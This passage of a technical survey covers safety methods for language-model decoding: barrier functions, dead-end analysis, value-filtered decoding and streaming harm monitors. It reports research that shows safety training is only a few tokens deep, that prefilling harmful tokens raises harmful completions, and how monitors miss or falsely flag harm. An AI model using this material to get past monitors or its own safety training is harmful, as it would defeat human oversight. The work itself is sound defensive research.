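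In the token example, no value of γ works. Token A keeps 75% of the starting score and token B keeps 62.5%. If γ is 0.625 or less, the filter passes both tokens, and 70% of runs still get stuck. If γ is between 0.625 and 0.75, it rejects B and keeps A, so every run gets stuck. Above 0.75, it rejects both at the start. A more cautious filter removes the safe route because that route starts with B, which lowers the score more than A does.

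Adding a margin to the safe set has the same weakness. Suppose every score must be at least ε and also satisfy the original rule. A margin of 0.4 or less doesn't separate the two routes, since both stay at or above 0.4 for the first two tokens. With a margin between 0.4 and 0.5, both routes get stuck at the second token. With a margin between 0.5 and 0.6, the filter rejects B immediately and keeps A. No stricter threshold on these scores can favour B, because A's scores are never lower than B's until the third token.

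A stricter rule helps when the score gives some early warning. If dangerous routes start to lose points sooner than safe ones, a higher γ or a wider margin can stop them while other options remain.

### Higher-order barriers and the first token

Control engineers have a more precise remedy for systems in which an input affects the score only after a delay. Braking changes a car's speed immediately, but its effect on the distance to the wall takes time to build up. A second-order barrier function adds the current rate of change of the score to an allowance that depends on its current value:

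h₁ = (rate of change of h) + α(h)

The function α is zero at zero and increases with h. The controller applies the barrier rule to h₁, which responds directly to the input. For the car, h is the distance d to the wall and α(h) = 0.25h, so h₁ = 0.25d − v. At 20 m/s, h₁ reaches zero 80 m from the wall, which leaves enough room to stop. But at 40 m/s, keeping h₁ from becoming negative can require braking at 10 m/s², twice what this car can manage.

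Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, apply this idea inside a transformer. They treat the network's depth as time, running from the first layer to the last as the model computes a single new token. Their controller can steer the vector of one token at the start of the prompt throughout. The other vectors follow the network's ordinary computations, which they approximate with a continuous model. A classifier scores the toxicity of the last token's vector, which the network uses to predict the next token. The function h is a fixed threshold minus this score.

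h depends only on the last token, so moving the first token's vector doesn't change h immediately. But attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token's vector draw on others, carries information from the first token to the last. The input to the first token therefore changes how the last token's vector is moving, and so changes h₁. The size of this effect depends on the classifier's gradient at the last token and on a matrix that describes how an input to the first token changes the movement of the last. If the gradient isn't zero and the matrix can produce movement in every available direction, an input of unlimited size can raise h₁ as fast as necessary.

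The central step in the proof shows that the matrix nearly always has this property. Silvestre and colleagues write its determinant as a function of the network's attention weights, then choose one simple set of weights for which the determinant isn't zero. The function is real analytic, meaning it equals a convergent power series around every point, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. So for any given state, the matrix has the property for almost every choice of weights.

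A very wide range of toxicity scores can therefore serve as second-order barrier functions. The score must be twice differentiable, and its gradient must be nonzero at the edge of the safe region and in the surrounding area that the proof covers. Within this model, the result proves that an admissible input exists, a guarantee that an ordinary classifier lacks.

This requires an unlimited input, like a car with unlimited braking force. Both h and h₁ must also be nonnegative at the start. The paper leaves the design of the controller to later work and includes no experiment with a language model.

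The main limitation for avoiding dead ends is that the guarantee covers only one pass through the model's layers. After each pass, the model appends a token to the text and begins another, and the guarantee applies to the new pass only if its starting state is also in the safe set. Silvestre and colleagues show that the controller can always act within a single pass, but they don't prove that a safe pass leads to a safe start for the next one, which is needed to show that the sequence of tokens is recursively feasible.

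### Keeping a distance from the boundary

Singh and colleagues build on the first-token result. They point out that the earlier controller may let h come arbitrarily close to zero, so a small error in the classifier or the model could push the text over the boundary. Their version uses a minimum margin ε and a higher target level for h. It also adds a penalty that grows without limit as h approaches the margin. One form of the penalty is

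V(h) = log( h / (h − ε) ).

With a margin of 0.1, the penalty V is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 1.10 at h = 0.15 and 2.40 at h = 0.11. Whenever h is below the target, the controller has to reduce V by raising h. With the researchers' settings (a target of 0.3 and a decay rate of 2), h has to rise at a rate of at least 0.115 per unit of time when it is at 0.2, and may fall at a rate of up to 0.28 when it is at 0.4. The ordinary barrier rule, by contrast, never forces h to rise while it is positive.

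Under the paper's assumptions, h never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower. But this guarantee covers a prompt that starts below the target only if it is already improving fast enough before the controller acts. The guarantee also assumes an unlimited control input, and the researchers say a limit could leave the controller with no admissible correction.

The researchers compared the two controllers in 150 simulated trials with a network of two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle. The median closest approach to the boundary was 0.340 with the margin-based controller and 0.080 with the earlier one. Neither controller let h become negative. The margin-based controller's typical input size was 24.2, about 56 times the earlier controller's 0.43. The result relies on there being no limit on input size, and a real language model might not produce coherent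 text under corrections that large.

In 1.3% of the trials, h fell below the margin, although the theorem rules this out. The researchers consider it plausible that this happened because the theorem assumes the controller updates its input continuously, while the simulation updated it at intervals. They also added disturbances designed to push h down. With a disturbance limit of 0.1, h became negative in 18% of trials with the margin-based controller and 55% with the earlier one. At 0.2, the figures were 65% and 78%. In this toy system, the margin protected much better against small disturbances than against larger ones.

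### Limiting tokens that lead to dead ends

Stricter rules and margins still depend on a text's current score or movement. Dead-end analysis starts from the ending instead. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trying different actions. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop a learning system from wasting time in dead ends. They note in their slides that the system receives a signal when it reaches a bad ending but not when it enters a dead end, which may happen much earlier.

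*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Doctors can't try out treatments on such patients just to collect data, so the records don't contain enough information to find the best treatment. But the records may still show which treatments tend to lead to death, so the researchers set out to identify treatments to avoid.

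To do this, they assign a reward of −1 to a bad ending and zero to everything else. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total reward after action a in state s if every later choice is the best possible. Then −Q*(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending, and 1 + Q*(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of avoiding one. The method limits the probability π(s, a) of choosing the action to

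π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q*(s, a).

If an action leads to a bad ending at least 80% of the time even with perfect choices afterwards, the system may choose it at most 20% of the time. If it always leads to a bad ending, the limit is zero. Q* is therefore a kind of value function.

Cao and colleagues (2023) extended the method to language models in *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis*. An action is now a token, and a bad ending is a toxic finished text. They replace certainty with a probability β because people may disagree about what is toxic. A "β-dead-end" is a text that will turn out toxic with probability at least β, and a token that leads to one may have probability at most 1 − β. They prove that limiting each token's probability to 1 + Q* satisfies this condition for every β.

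Suppose that, in the token example, texts beginning with A turn out toxic with probability 0.9 and those beginning with B with probability 0.1. The limits are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Reducing A from 0.7 to 0.1 and giving B the rest lowers the overall probability of a toxic text from 0.66 to 0.18. If the designer instead cut A to 0.1, left B at 0.3 and then rescaled, A would rise back to 0.25, above its limit.

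The bound applies to each token separately and doesn't limit the total risk. If ten tokens are possible, each with a probability of 0.1 and a 90% chance of leading to a toxic text, every token is within its limit, but the finished text will still be toxic nine times out of ten. So the bound can make a model less likely to enter a dead end, but it may do nothing once the model is in one.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a threshold, here written ε, and use the stricter limit (1 + Q − ε)/(1 − ε), where Q is a learned estimate. With ε = 0.3, a token with a 50% risk has a limit of 0.29, and the method removes any token with a risk of 70% or more. The researchers warn that a high threshold may leave the model without usable tokens.

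They trained a small GPT-2 model to estimate Q from about 312,000 texts, using the tokens that actually followed in the data. The usual way to learn Q* assumes that the best next token will follow. With a vocabulary this large, the estimator would nearly always rate some untested token as harmless, so almost every text would appear safe. Values learned from the actual tokens describe what tends to happen when a model continues in its usual way, which makes the limits stricter than necessary if a controller can still steer the text to safety. Zhang and colleagues criticise the same kind of caution.

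The method worked well on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. A GPT-2 model produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 83.2% of the toxic openings. With the limits in place and ε = 0.4, this fell to 18.5%. A simpler method, which generated up to four complete texts and checked each one for toxicity, reduced it to 32.2%. Combining the two reduced it to 4.6%.

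On a harder set of openings, the limits with ε = 0.3 reduced the share of GPT-2 XL's texts that were toxic from 61.1% to 10.1%. Self-Debiasing, which reduces the probability of tokens that the model favours when told to be toxic, reduced it to 29.5%. When people compared 150 pairs of texts from these two methods, they judged the new method's text less toxic in 26.6% of cases, more toxic in 15.3% and equally toxic in 58%. These judgements support the automatic result, but they show a smaller difference.

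The same Q estimates, trained on text from GPT-2 XL, also worked with GPT-3, reducing the share of toxic texts from 53.8% to 4.9%. Both models are much older than current ones, and the tests used short continuations, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a long answer from a modern chatbot.

One of Cao and colleagues' examples shows what happens when the method starts late. The prompt describes a taxi driver shouting as he drives away. Without the method, GPT-2 XL continued it with a death threat that an automatic scorer rated 96.2% likely to be toxic. The rating was 2.6% when the method started at the first token and 5.4% when it started after the model had written "I'm going to". When it started only after "I'm going to kill", it could only change the victim to "something", and the rating was 44.1%.

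## How early harmful text is decided and can be detected

In the taxi-driver example, starting the method one token later made the difference between a mild sentence and a threat. A longer answer may also have a point after which a correction achieves little, and where that point falls determines how far ahead a safety method has to look.

A harmful outcome is fixed if every continuation of the prefix that the controller could still allow is harmful. It is likely if the model would usually produce harm without intervention. It is predictable if some measurement of the prefix or hidden state separates harmful endings from harmless ones better than chance. Researchers often measure this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from hidden states.

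Suppose a model continues a certain prefix harmfully 30% of the time, compared with 1% for an average prefix. A probe that detects this difference is useful, but the prefix doesn't determine whether the continuation will be harmful, and most continuations are harmless.

### How far safety training reaches into an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much safety training changes a model's predictions at each position in an answer. They had another model write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions. At every token of these answers, they computed the KL divergence between the predictions of a safety-trained model and those of its pretrained version. For both Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

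This pattern can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model completes a harmful opening harmfully 90% of the time, both before and after safety training. If training lowers the probability of such an opening from 0.5 to 0.001, the overall probability of a harmful answer falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, even though the model is just as dangerous once the opening is in place.

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of openings in both directions. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers began its answer with one of five short refusal phrases, this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They then gave the safety-trained version the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. The table shows how often the result was harmful, before and after some extra training:

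| Harmful tokens already in place | Original safety training | With extra training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Without a harmful opening, the share of harmful answers was close to zero. The first five harmful tokens produced most of the increase, and another 35 added only 15 percentage points. Even after 40 harmful tokens, 43% of the answers did not turn out harmful, so the opening made a harmful answer likely but not certain.

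The extra training used 256 harmful requests, and in about half of the training cases the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The trained model recovered from nearly all the openings in the test but became slightly less helpful in general. Whether a prefix leads to harm or a refusal can therefore depend on the model.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why standard training has so little effect on later tokens. The push towards a correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so a token at 0.01 gets 99 times the push of a token at 0.99. Once a refusal has begun, even a pretrained model gives high probability to the tokens that continue it, so training on those tokens changes the model much less than training on the first ones.

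Their measurements support a weaker version of this argument. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but it levelled off at around 0.5, whereas their proof assumes a probability close to one. At 0.5, the push is half its maximum, so there is still something to learn from the later tokens. Lyu and colleagues also found that a response can change course even after a long refusal, so a safe opening doesn't guarantee a safe response.

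More recent work suggests that where the decision occurs depends on training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with a version that presents the pairs in stages. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression of tokens from unsafe answers rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and proposes a model that writes an assessment of the request, followed by a token for its decision. The effect of training was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. The model therefore still commits at a particular point, but later in its output.

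Diffusion language models, which fill in a text over many passes instead of writing it from left to right, also seem to refuse early. In *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), refusal words were most often the leading candidates within the first 8% of passes and the first 2% to 8% of positions. This result doesn't show whether a model could still reverse a harmful start.

### Planning inside the model

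Openings are visible in the text, but a method that works on hidden states might do better if those states contain information about words the model hasn't written yet. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways this could happen, called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful for later tokens, even if it doesn't help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the next token happens to be useful for later ones too.

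To tell these apart, the researchers changed how models are trained. Training normally uses the error at a later token to adjust the computations at earlier tokens too, which rewards preparing information for later use. The researchers blocked this adjustment to produce "myopic" models, which could still read their earlier hidden states but were not trained to prepare them for later tokens.

On an artificial task that required preparation, normally trained models had an error of at most 0.096. Myopic models, which are trained without any incentive to plan, had errors of 0.97 to 1.26, and always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26. On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. A normally trained GPT-2 had an average prediction loss of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for a myopic version and 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens. The myopic version therefore kept about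 94% of the benefit of earlier context.

This is good evidence that a probe can find information about later words in a model that hasn't planned them. It is weaker evidence about current models, because the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size and the largest model in the study had only 2.8 billion parameters. The horizon also seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the hidden states mostly held information about the next few tokens in one setting, but held a comparatively large amount about more distant tokens in a task that required it.

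Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because the last word of a line has to fit a sound chosen earlier. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended its second line with "rabbit", the seventh word of that line. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

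When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote towards "habit" instead, which changed words in the middle of the line as well as the ending. Suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" affected the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

The plan therefore had a causal effect on the text, and "rabbit" was a likely ending before the line began. But the researchers could replace the planned word, so the ending wasn't fixed. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some.

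Reading a future word from a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses that information. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui trained probes on models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and the signal was stronger in larger models. They then used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity recorded on another text, and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. In the other models, changing that hidden state wouldn't have been an effective way to change the ending.

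Smaller models may still prepare a rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering earlier in the text could change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, across many models. The two results are compatible if most models keep the information at the rhyming word of the first line rather than at the line break. A safety method may therefore be able to use a good probe to decide when to intervene, but not where.

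### Detecting harm in a partial answer

A streaming monitor reads an answer while the model is writing it and can stop the model partway through. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built one from about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They used a language model to find the harmful sentences, then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. The monitor scores each new token and stops the answer once it has flagged a set number of them, between one and ten, as harmful.

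The researchers compared it with ordinary detectors, which they trained on complete answers. The table gives the macro F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for harmful and harmless answers and has a maximum of 100:

| Detector size (parameters) | Ordinary detector, complete answer | Ordinary detector, growing answer | Streaming monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
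| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

Ordinary detectors did much worse when they had to judge an answer repeatedly as it grew. The largest one wrongly flagged 37% of harmless answers. Miyaoka and Inoue feared this problem with their sentiment classifier. Training on unfinished text largely solved it here.

The monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within their first 10% of tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. On average, it needed 18% of the tokens. The F1 scores measure the accuracy of its final verdicts, not its accuracy at that point, and it clears an answer only after reading it to the end.

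In most cases, the monitor probably detected harm that had already begun rather than predicting it. The harmful answers averaged about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. About a third of the words in these answers were labelled harmful, and they were spread fairly evenly from beginning to end, so a typical answer would contain about 25 of them by the time the monitor stopped it.

Very early detection may also come from the prompt. Nearly 99% of the harmful answers in this dataset were responses to harmful prompts. A rule that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would have a macro F1 score of about 78 on the full dataset. The monitor scored much higher, so it must have used the answers too, but the prompt could still explain some of the earliest alarms.

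Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested for this shortcut in *HaloGuard 2.0*. They paired a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, so a monitor could distinguish the two cases only by the answers. A monitor they had trained on conventional data classified both answers correctly in 13.9% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer. The monitor did worse than chance because it tended to give both answers the same verdict.

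The training data caused this failure. Of 144,721 unsafe answers, only 2.2% contained any safe text before the harm began, so the monitor could do well in training by judging the prompt. The researchers added about 106,000 corrective answers, and about half of the unsafe ones turned harmful partway through. The average F1 score over six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, with 38% fewer false alarms. These are a company's results for its own product, but the initial failure is a good reason to distrust early detection figures from any test without matched pairs.

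Monitors also differ in where their training labels mark the start of harm. Lenin and colleagues use the first character of the passage that makes the answer unsafe. They contrast this with Qwen3Guard-Stream, an earlier monitor whose developers sampled continuations from every prefix of an unsafe answer. Its label starts at the earliest prefix from which most continuations are unsafe, once a language model has confirmed it. Training on this label teaches a monitor to recognise when harm has become likely, whereas the label used by Lenin and colleagues teaches it to recognise harm that is already present.

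Measuring by percentage of the answer hides this difference. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) uses a more informative measure for a detector that reads hidden states. It counts how many unsafe passages the detector has flagged by their labelled start, and by 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens later. This measures delay after harm begins, but researchers could use the same method to count tokens before it.

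Detectors based on hidden states may also be reading them at the wrong tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's reply into the middle of an answer. A simple probe separated harmful from harmless answers much better at these inserted tokens than at the last token the model had written, and the separation improved as the answer got longer. BarrierSteer reads the states of ordinary tokens, so it may be using a weaker signal than is available, although its curved barriers can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss.

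Acting on weak early evidence leads to false alarms. *FreoStream* (2026) lists blocking sensitive but harmless text as a main weakness of existing streaming monitors. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that judgements on single tokens are unstable, especially when evidence of harm builds up gradually, so it checks each sentence before releasing it to the user. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still checks every token, but releases each one only after it passes. Holding text back lets a system detect harm slightly late without exposing the user to it.

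### Horizons for insults and instructions

The evidence suggests that different harms need different horizons, though none of these experiments compared them directly. An insult takes only a few tokens. The rhyme experiments show that a model can prepare a word about seven words ahead, and Karnik and Bansal's hidden-state method, BRT-Align, has a lead of 7 to 10 tokens. If the model prepares insults in a similar way, a horizon of about ten tokens could be enough to prevent many of them.

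The first ten tokens of an answer can make dangerous instructions likely, and those instructions may run to hundreds of words. If the dangerous detail comes 200 tokens later, a ten-token trial continuation from the opening may contain nothing harmful. The controller would need either a much longer continuation or a score that estimates, from the prompt and the opening, how likely the answer is to become harmful. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that such a score could be useful from the first few tokens.

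Some answers only turn harmful later. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that condemns poaching, continues with "However" and then offers a guide to it. Their monitor responded to such conjunctions, which come shortly before the harmful part. In these cases, the useful warning may be only a few tokens long, even though the whole answer is longer. Monitors have been trained on few such answers if their training data resembles the first HaloGuard dataset.

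At the other extreme, a harmful answer may be only one to three tokens long, such as a "yes" when agreeing is harmful, and a rule that waits for a long run of suspicious tokens would miss it. Lenin and colleagues require their stopping rule to work on answers this short, so it stops the model after one token with a harm score of at least 0.975, or after two in a row with scores of at least 0.70.

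## Choosing tokens by how the text is predicted to end

If a controller's score already reflects how the text is likely to end, the controller can avoid a problem hundreds of tokens away by checking one token at a time, without generating a long continuation.

Let V(x) be the probability that the finished text will be safe if the base model continues from the prefix x without any intervention. Once the text is finished, V is one if the text is safe and zero if it isn't. V differs from the worst-case value function in Wang and colleagues' tutorial, which assumes the best available input at every step.

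### Why some token never lowers the value

From x, the base model chooses token t with probability P(t | x), and the probability of a safe ending is then V(x, t). Averaging over all possible tokens has to give back the original probability:

V(x) = Σ_t P(t | x) V(x, t).

V(x) is an average over the tokens that the base model might choose, so at least one of them has a value of V(x) or more. An ordinary classifier score doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier dead-end example, the text scored 0.4 after token A and one more token, yet every candidate for the third token had a negative score.

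Suppose a filter allows a token only if V(x, t) ≥ c, for some c above zero, and the prompt has a value of at least c. By the averaging property, at least one next token passes. Appending a token that passes gives a new prefix whose value is also at least c, so the same argument applies at every step and the filter never runs out of tokens. A finished text has a value of one if it is safe and zero if it is not. Since the filter keeps the value at or above c, every finished text is safe.

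This argument holds only if the value function V is exact and the search covers the full vocabulary. The text must also end, which a length limit ensures as long as V is defined to count texts that reach the limit as finished.

In the earlier token tree, if runs that get stuck after A count as unsafe and runs that begin with B count as safe, then V is 0 after A, 1 after B, and 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 at the start. With c = 0.2, the filter rejects A immediately. The barrier filter also checked one token ahead, but it used a score that was higher after A than after B. So whether a one-step check is short-sighted depends on the function it checks.

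Any positive c gives the guarantee, because V is above zero exactly when the base model could still write a safe ending. A very small c removes little more than dead ends, but lets the text reach prefixes that the base model would nearly always continue unsafely. The filter then has to force improbable tokens later, so a larger c may be worth the extra rejections early in the text.

### Multiplying by the value

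Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, used a value function for text generation well before the current interest in barrier functions. They wanted to give a text some property, such as a topic or a formal style, without retraining the model. Their method multiplies each token's probability by the predicted probability that the finished text will have the property, and then rescales. With safety as the property, the new distribution is

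Q(t | x) = P(t | x) V(x, t) / V(x).

This is Bayes' rule, and the averaging property is the reason why dividing by V(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the formula over all the tokens of a text cancels every value except the first and the last:

Q(text) = P(text) × V(text) / V(prompt).

An unsafe text has a final value of zero, so it gets probability zero. Every safe text becomes more likely by the same factor. With an exact V, the method would have the same effect as generating complete texts until one is safe. Its divergence over whole texts is −log V(prompt), the smallest possible for any method that removes every unsafe text. In the token tree this is −log 0.3, or about 1.2.

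### The Gibbs tilt

A designer may not want to pay that much to remove every risk. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, instead look for the distribution Q that maximises

λ Σ_t Q(t) V(x, t) − D_KL(Q ‖ P).

The first part rewards tokens with a high value, the second penalises any departure from the base model, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. The solution is

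Q(t) ∝ P(t) exp(λV(x, t)),

which statisticians call a Gibbs distribution. To prove this, write Z for the sum of P(t) exp(λV(x, t)) over all tokens and Q_λ for the rescaled distribution. The objective then equals log Z − D_KL(Q ‖ Q_λ), which is largest when Q = Q_λ.

The objective comes from reinforcement learning. Developers often train a chatbot to earn a high reward but penalise it for diverging from the original model, so that it keeps its fluency and other abilities. Mudgal and colleagues solve a version of this problem at each token during generation, without changing the model's parameters. Their version isn't quite equivalent to the usual one, which balances reward and divergence over whole texts, and they describe theirs as more restrictive.

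The tilt and the threshold behave differently in the token tree:

| Rule | Probability of A | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 70% | 0 |
| Tilt, λ = 2 | 24% | 0.45 |
| Tilt, λ = 5 | 1.5% | 1.11 |
| Multiplying by V | 0% | 1.20 |
| Threshold, c = 0.2 | 0% | 1.20 |

At λ = 2, the tilt still leads to the dead end in about a quarter of runs. A larger λ reduces this, but exp(λV) is never zero, so the tilt can't rule out any token to which the base model gives nonzero probability. For the same reason, it always leaves at least one token to choose, even when V is badly estimated.

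With c = 0.5, the threshold removes a token with a value of 0.49 but keeps one at 0.51, and it leaves that token's probability relative to a token at 0.99 the same as under the base model. The tilt changes the probabilities of tokens with similar values by similar factors. Which behaviour is better depends partly on whether the designer wants to weigh unsafe text against fluency or to prevent it.

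### Learning the value from finished texts

Since computing V exactly is impractical, researchers train a network to estimate it. The simplest way is to label finished texts as safe or unsafe and give every prefix the label of its full text.

Giving an innocent opening the label "unsafe" may look like a mistake, but it is what makes the network predictive. Suppose ten training texts share the same prefix and three of them end safely. A network that assigns this prefix the value v has an average squared error of

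0.3(1 − v)² + 0.7v²,

which is lowest at v = 0.3. All the labels are zero or one, yet the best answer is the share of texts that end safely. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, has the same minimum. Long prefixes almost never repeat, of course, so in practice the network has to generalise from similar ones.

Mudgal and colleagues prove a version of this for their prefix scorer, the network that estimates the value. If the base model generated the training texts, training on final outcomes updates the network in the same direction, on average, as training on the true values would. They call this method CD-FUDGE because Yang and Klein's FUDGE used the same labels.

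Their other method, CD-Q, uses the averaging property to set its training targets. For an unfinished prefix, the target is the average of the network's current estimates for all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For a finished text, the target is the real outcome, and repeated training carries that information back to earlier prefixes. CD-Q can learn from texts that the base model didn't write, but it needs the base model's probabilities for every possible next token.

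A classifier trained only on complete texts, like Miyaoka and Inoue's, scores a prefix as though the text ended there. The same network could become a value estimator if it were also trained on prefixes labelled with their eventual outcomes.

### What the early token-by-token methods achieved

In one test, Yang and Klein used FUDGE to complete rhyming couplets. They gave GPT-2 the first line of a couplet from one of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, and it had to write a second line that had ten syllables, followed the right stress pattern, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. They trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings on texts drawn from 10 million that GPT-2 had generated, almost none of which contained a correct couplet.

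GPT-2 alone never succeeded. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE 44%. One couplet shows the planning involved. The line had to rhyme with "fear", and after seven syllables FUDGE could have written "clear" next. It wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable.

A test of topic control compared FUDGE with a one-step method that added a fixed bonus to the probability scores of listed topic words. The one-step method could only favour a topic word as the next token, and it often just repeated words from the list. Human judges considered 49% of its texts to be on topic and rated their fluency at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 75% and 4.2 for FUDGE. FUDGE could favour words that lead towards a topic without belonging to it. In a text about space, it wrote of "a mysterious ship" that would land on Earth, although "ship" wasn't on the list.

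Rhyme and metre can also be enforced with a simpler check. Yang and Klein point out that an earlier poetry system did this by never choosing a word that immediately broke the rules. This only works if a program can recognise a violation as soon as it happens, which isn't possible for topic or formality. For safety, it depends on the type of violation, since a single slur is easy to catch when it appears, but a set of instructions may become dangerous only once it includes enough of the steps.

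Mudgal and colleagues tested token-by-token control on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 against DPO and IPO, two methods that retrain the model on comparisons between answers. Both scorers increased answer length more than DPO and IPO did at the same divergence. Token-by-token control was little better than these baselines at making answers more helpful and harmless.

The scorers themselves were probably part of the problem. Given two complete answers, they identified the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training signal and 50% for guessing. A scorer this weak on finished answers is unlikely to be reliable on unfinished ones. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the weakness to noisy training data. The same scorers did help when the researchers used them to choose between longer blocks of text, so they contained some useful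 information that token-by-token control didn't use.

### How much foresight BarrierSteer has

Tran and colleagues also trained BarrierSteer on outcome labels, so its barriers are partly predictive even though the correction looks only one step ahead.

The barriers don't learn a probability, however, because the training loss is different. Consider a group of indistinguishable hidden states, of which a share p comes from safe responses. For a single barrier with value b, the average penalty is

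p · max(0, −b) + w(1 − p) · max(0, b + ε),

where w is the weight that the researchers give to unsafe states and ε is the margin. If p is greater than w(1 − p), the penalty is lowest at b = 0. If p is smaller, it is lowest at b = −ε. With w = 1, the barrier thus learns only whether a safe ending is more likely than not. A larger w moves the dividing line up, to p = 0.9 for w = 9.

So BarrierSteer's learned safe set is roughly the set of hidden states whose value is above some threshold, much like the set that a value filter allows. But the barrier's size is a poor measure of how likely harm is. The penalty is lowest at b = 0 both for a state with a 51% chance of a safe ending and for one with a 99% chance. The steering formula then uses the barrier's size and gradient, even though the loss ties neither to a probability. The barrier also lacks the averaging property, so a nonnegative barrier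 now doesn't guarantee that some next token will keep it nonnegative.

The labels also come from responses to a particular mixture of attack prompts. A hidden state that usually precedes harm under those attacks may usually precede a harmless answer in ordinary use. The barriers could therefore predict harm less well outside the setting where Tran and colleagues trained them.

### A threshold with a limit on needless interventions

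A filter that checks values can also change answers that would have been fine, because it replaces a token when a text's value dips below c, even if the value would have recovered. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use the threshold rule described above and ask how often this happens.

Their filter removes every token with a value below c and rescales the remaining probabilities, which is the smallest change in KL divergence for the same reason as in CBF-LLM. They prove that, from every prefix it reaches, the filtered model is at least as likely to finish safely as the base model would be, because removing values below c cannot lower the mean. The theorem assumes that the filter always finds an allowed token. With exact values and the full vocabulary, the averaging property guarantees this for any prompt whose value is at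 least c.

The bound on needless interventions uses the odds against a safe ending, (1 − V)/V. Among texts that do end safely, the expected next value of these odds equals their current value, whatever has happened so far. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the odds ever reach k times their starting value in such texts is therefore at most 1/k.

Take a prompt for which the base model's answer is safe 90% of the time, so that the odds against safety start at one to nine. For V to fall below 0.5, the odds have to rise more than ninefold, which happens in at most one in nine safe texts, or about 11%. For V to fall below 0.1, they have to rise more than 81-fold, which happens in at most 1.2%. In general, if p is the value of the prompt, the share of safe texts that the filter disturbs is at most

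c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

For a mixture of prompts, one can replace p with the overall share of safe answers, because prompts that rarely lead to safe answers also contribute few safe answers to the average. The bound is loose when the base model is often unsafe. For example, if only half of its answers are safe, the bound at c = 0.5 is 100%.

An estimated value function may not behave like a fair game, so the researchers also choose the threshold from data. They record the lowest estimated value along each of a set of safe answers written by the base model, and set c so that only a chosen share, α, of these lowest values falls below it. With 860 safe answers and α = 5%, at most 42 answers may have a lowest value below the threshold. This limits the average rate of needless interventions to α however bad the estimator is, provided that the new prompts and answers resemble the ones used to set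 the threshold. A bad estimator leads to a lower threshold and less protection. The guarantee covers only answers that were safe anyway, so it doesn't limit how many unsafe answers get through.

### What the value filter did in experiments

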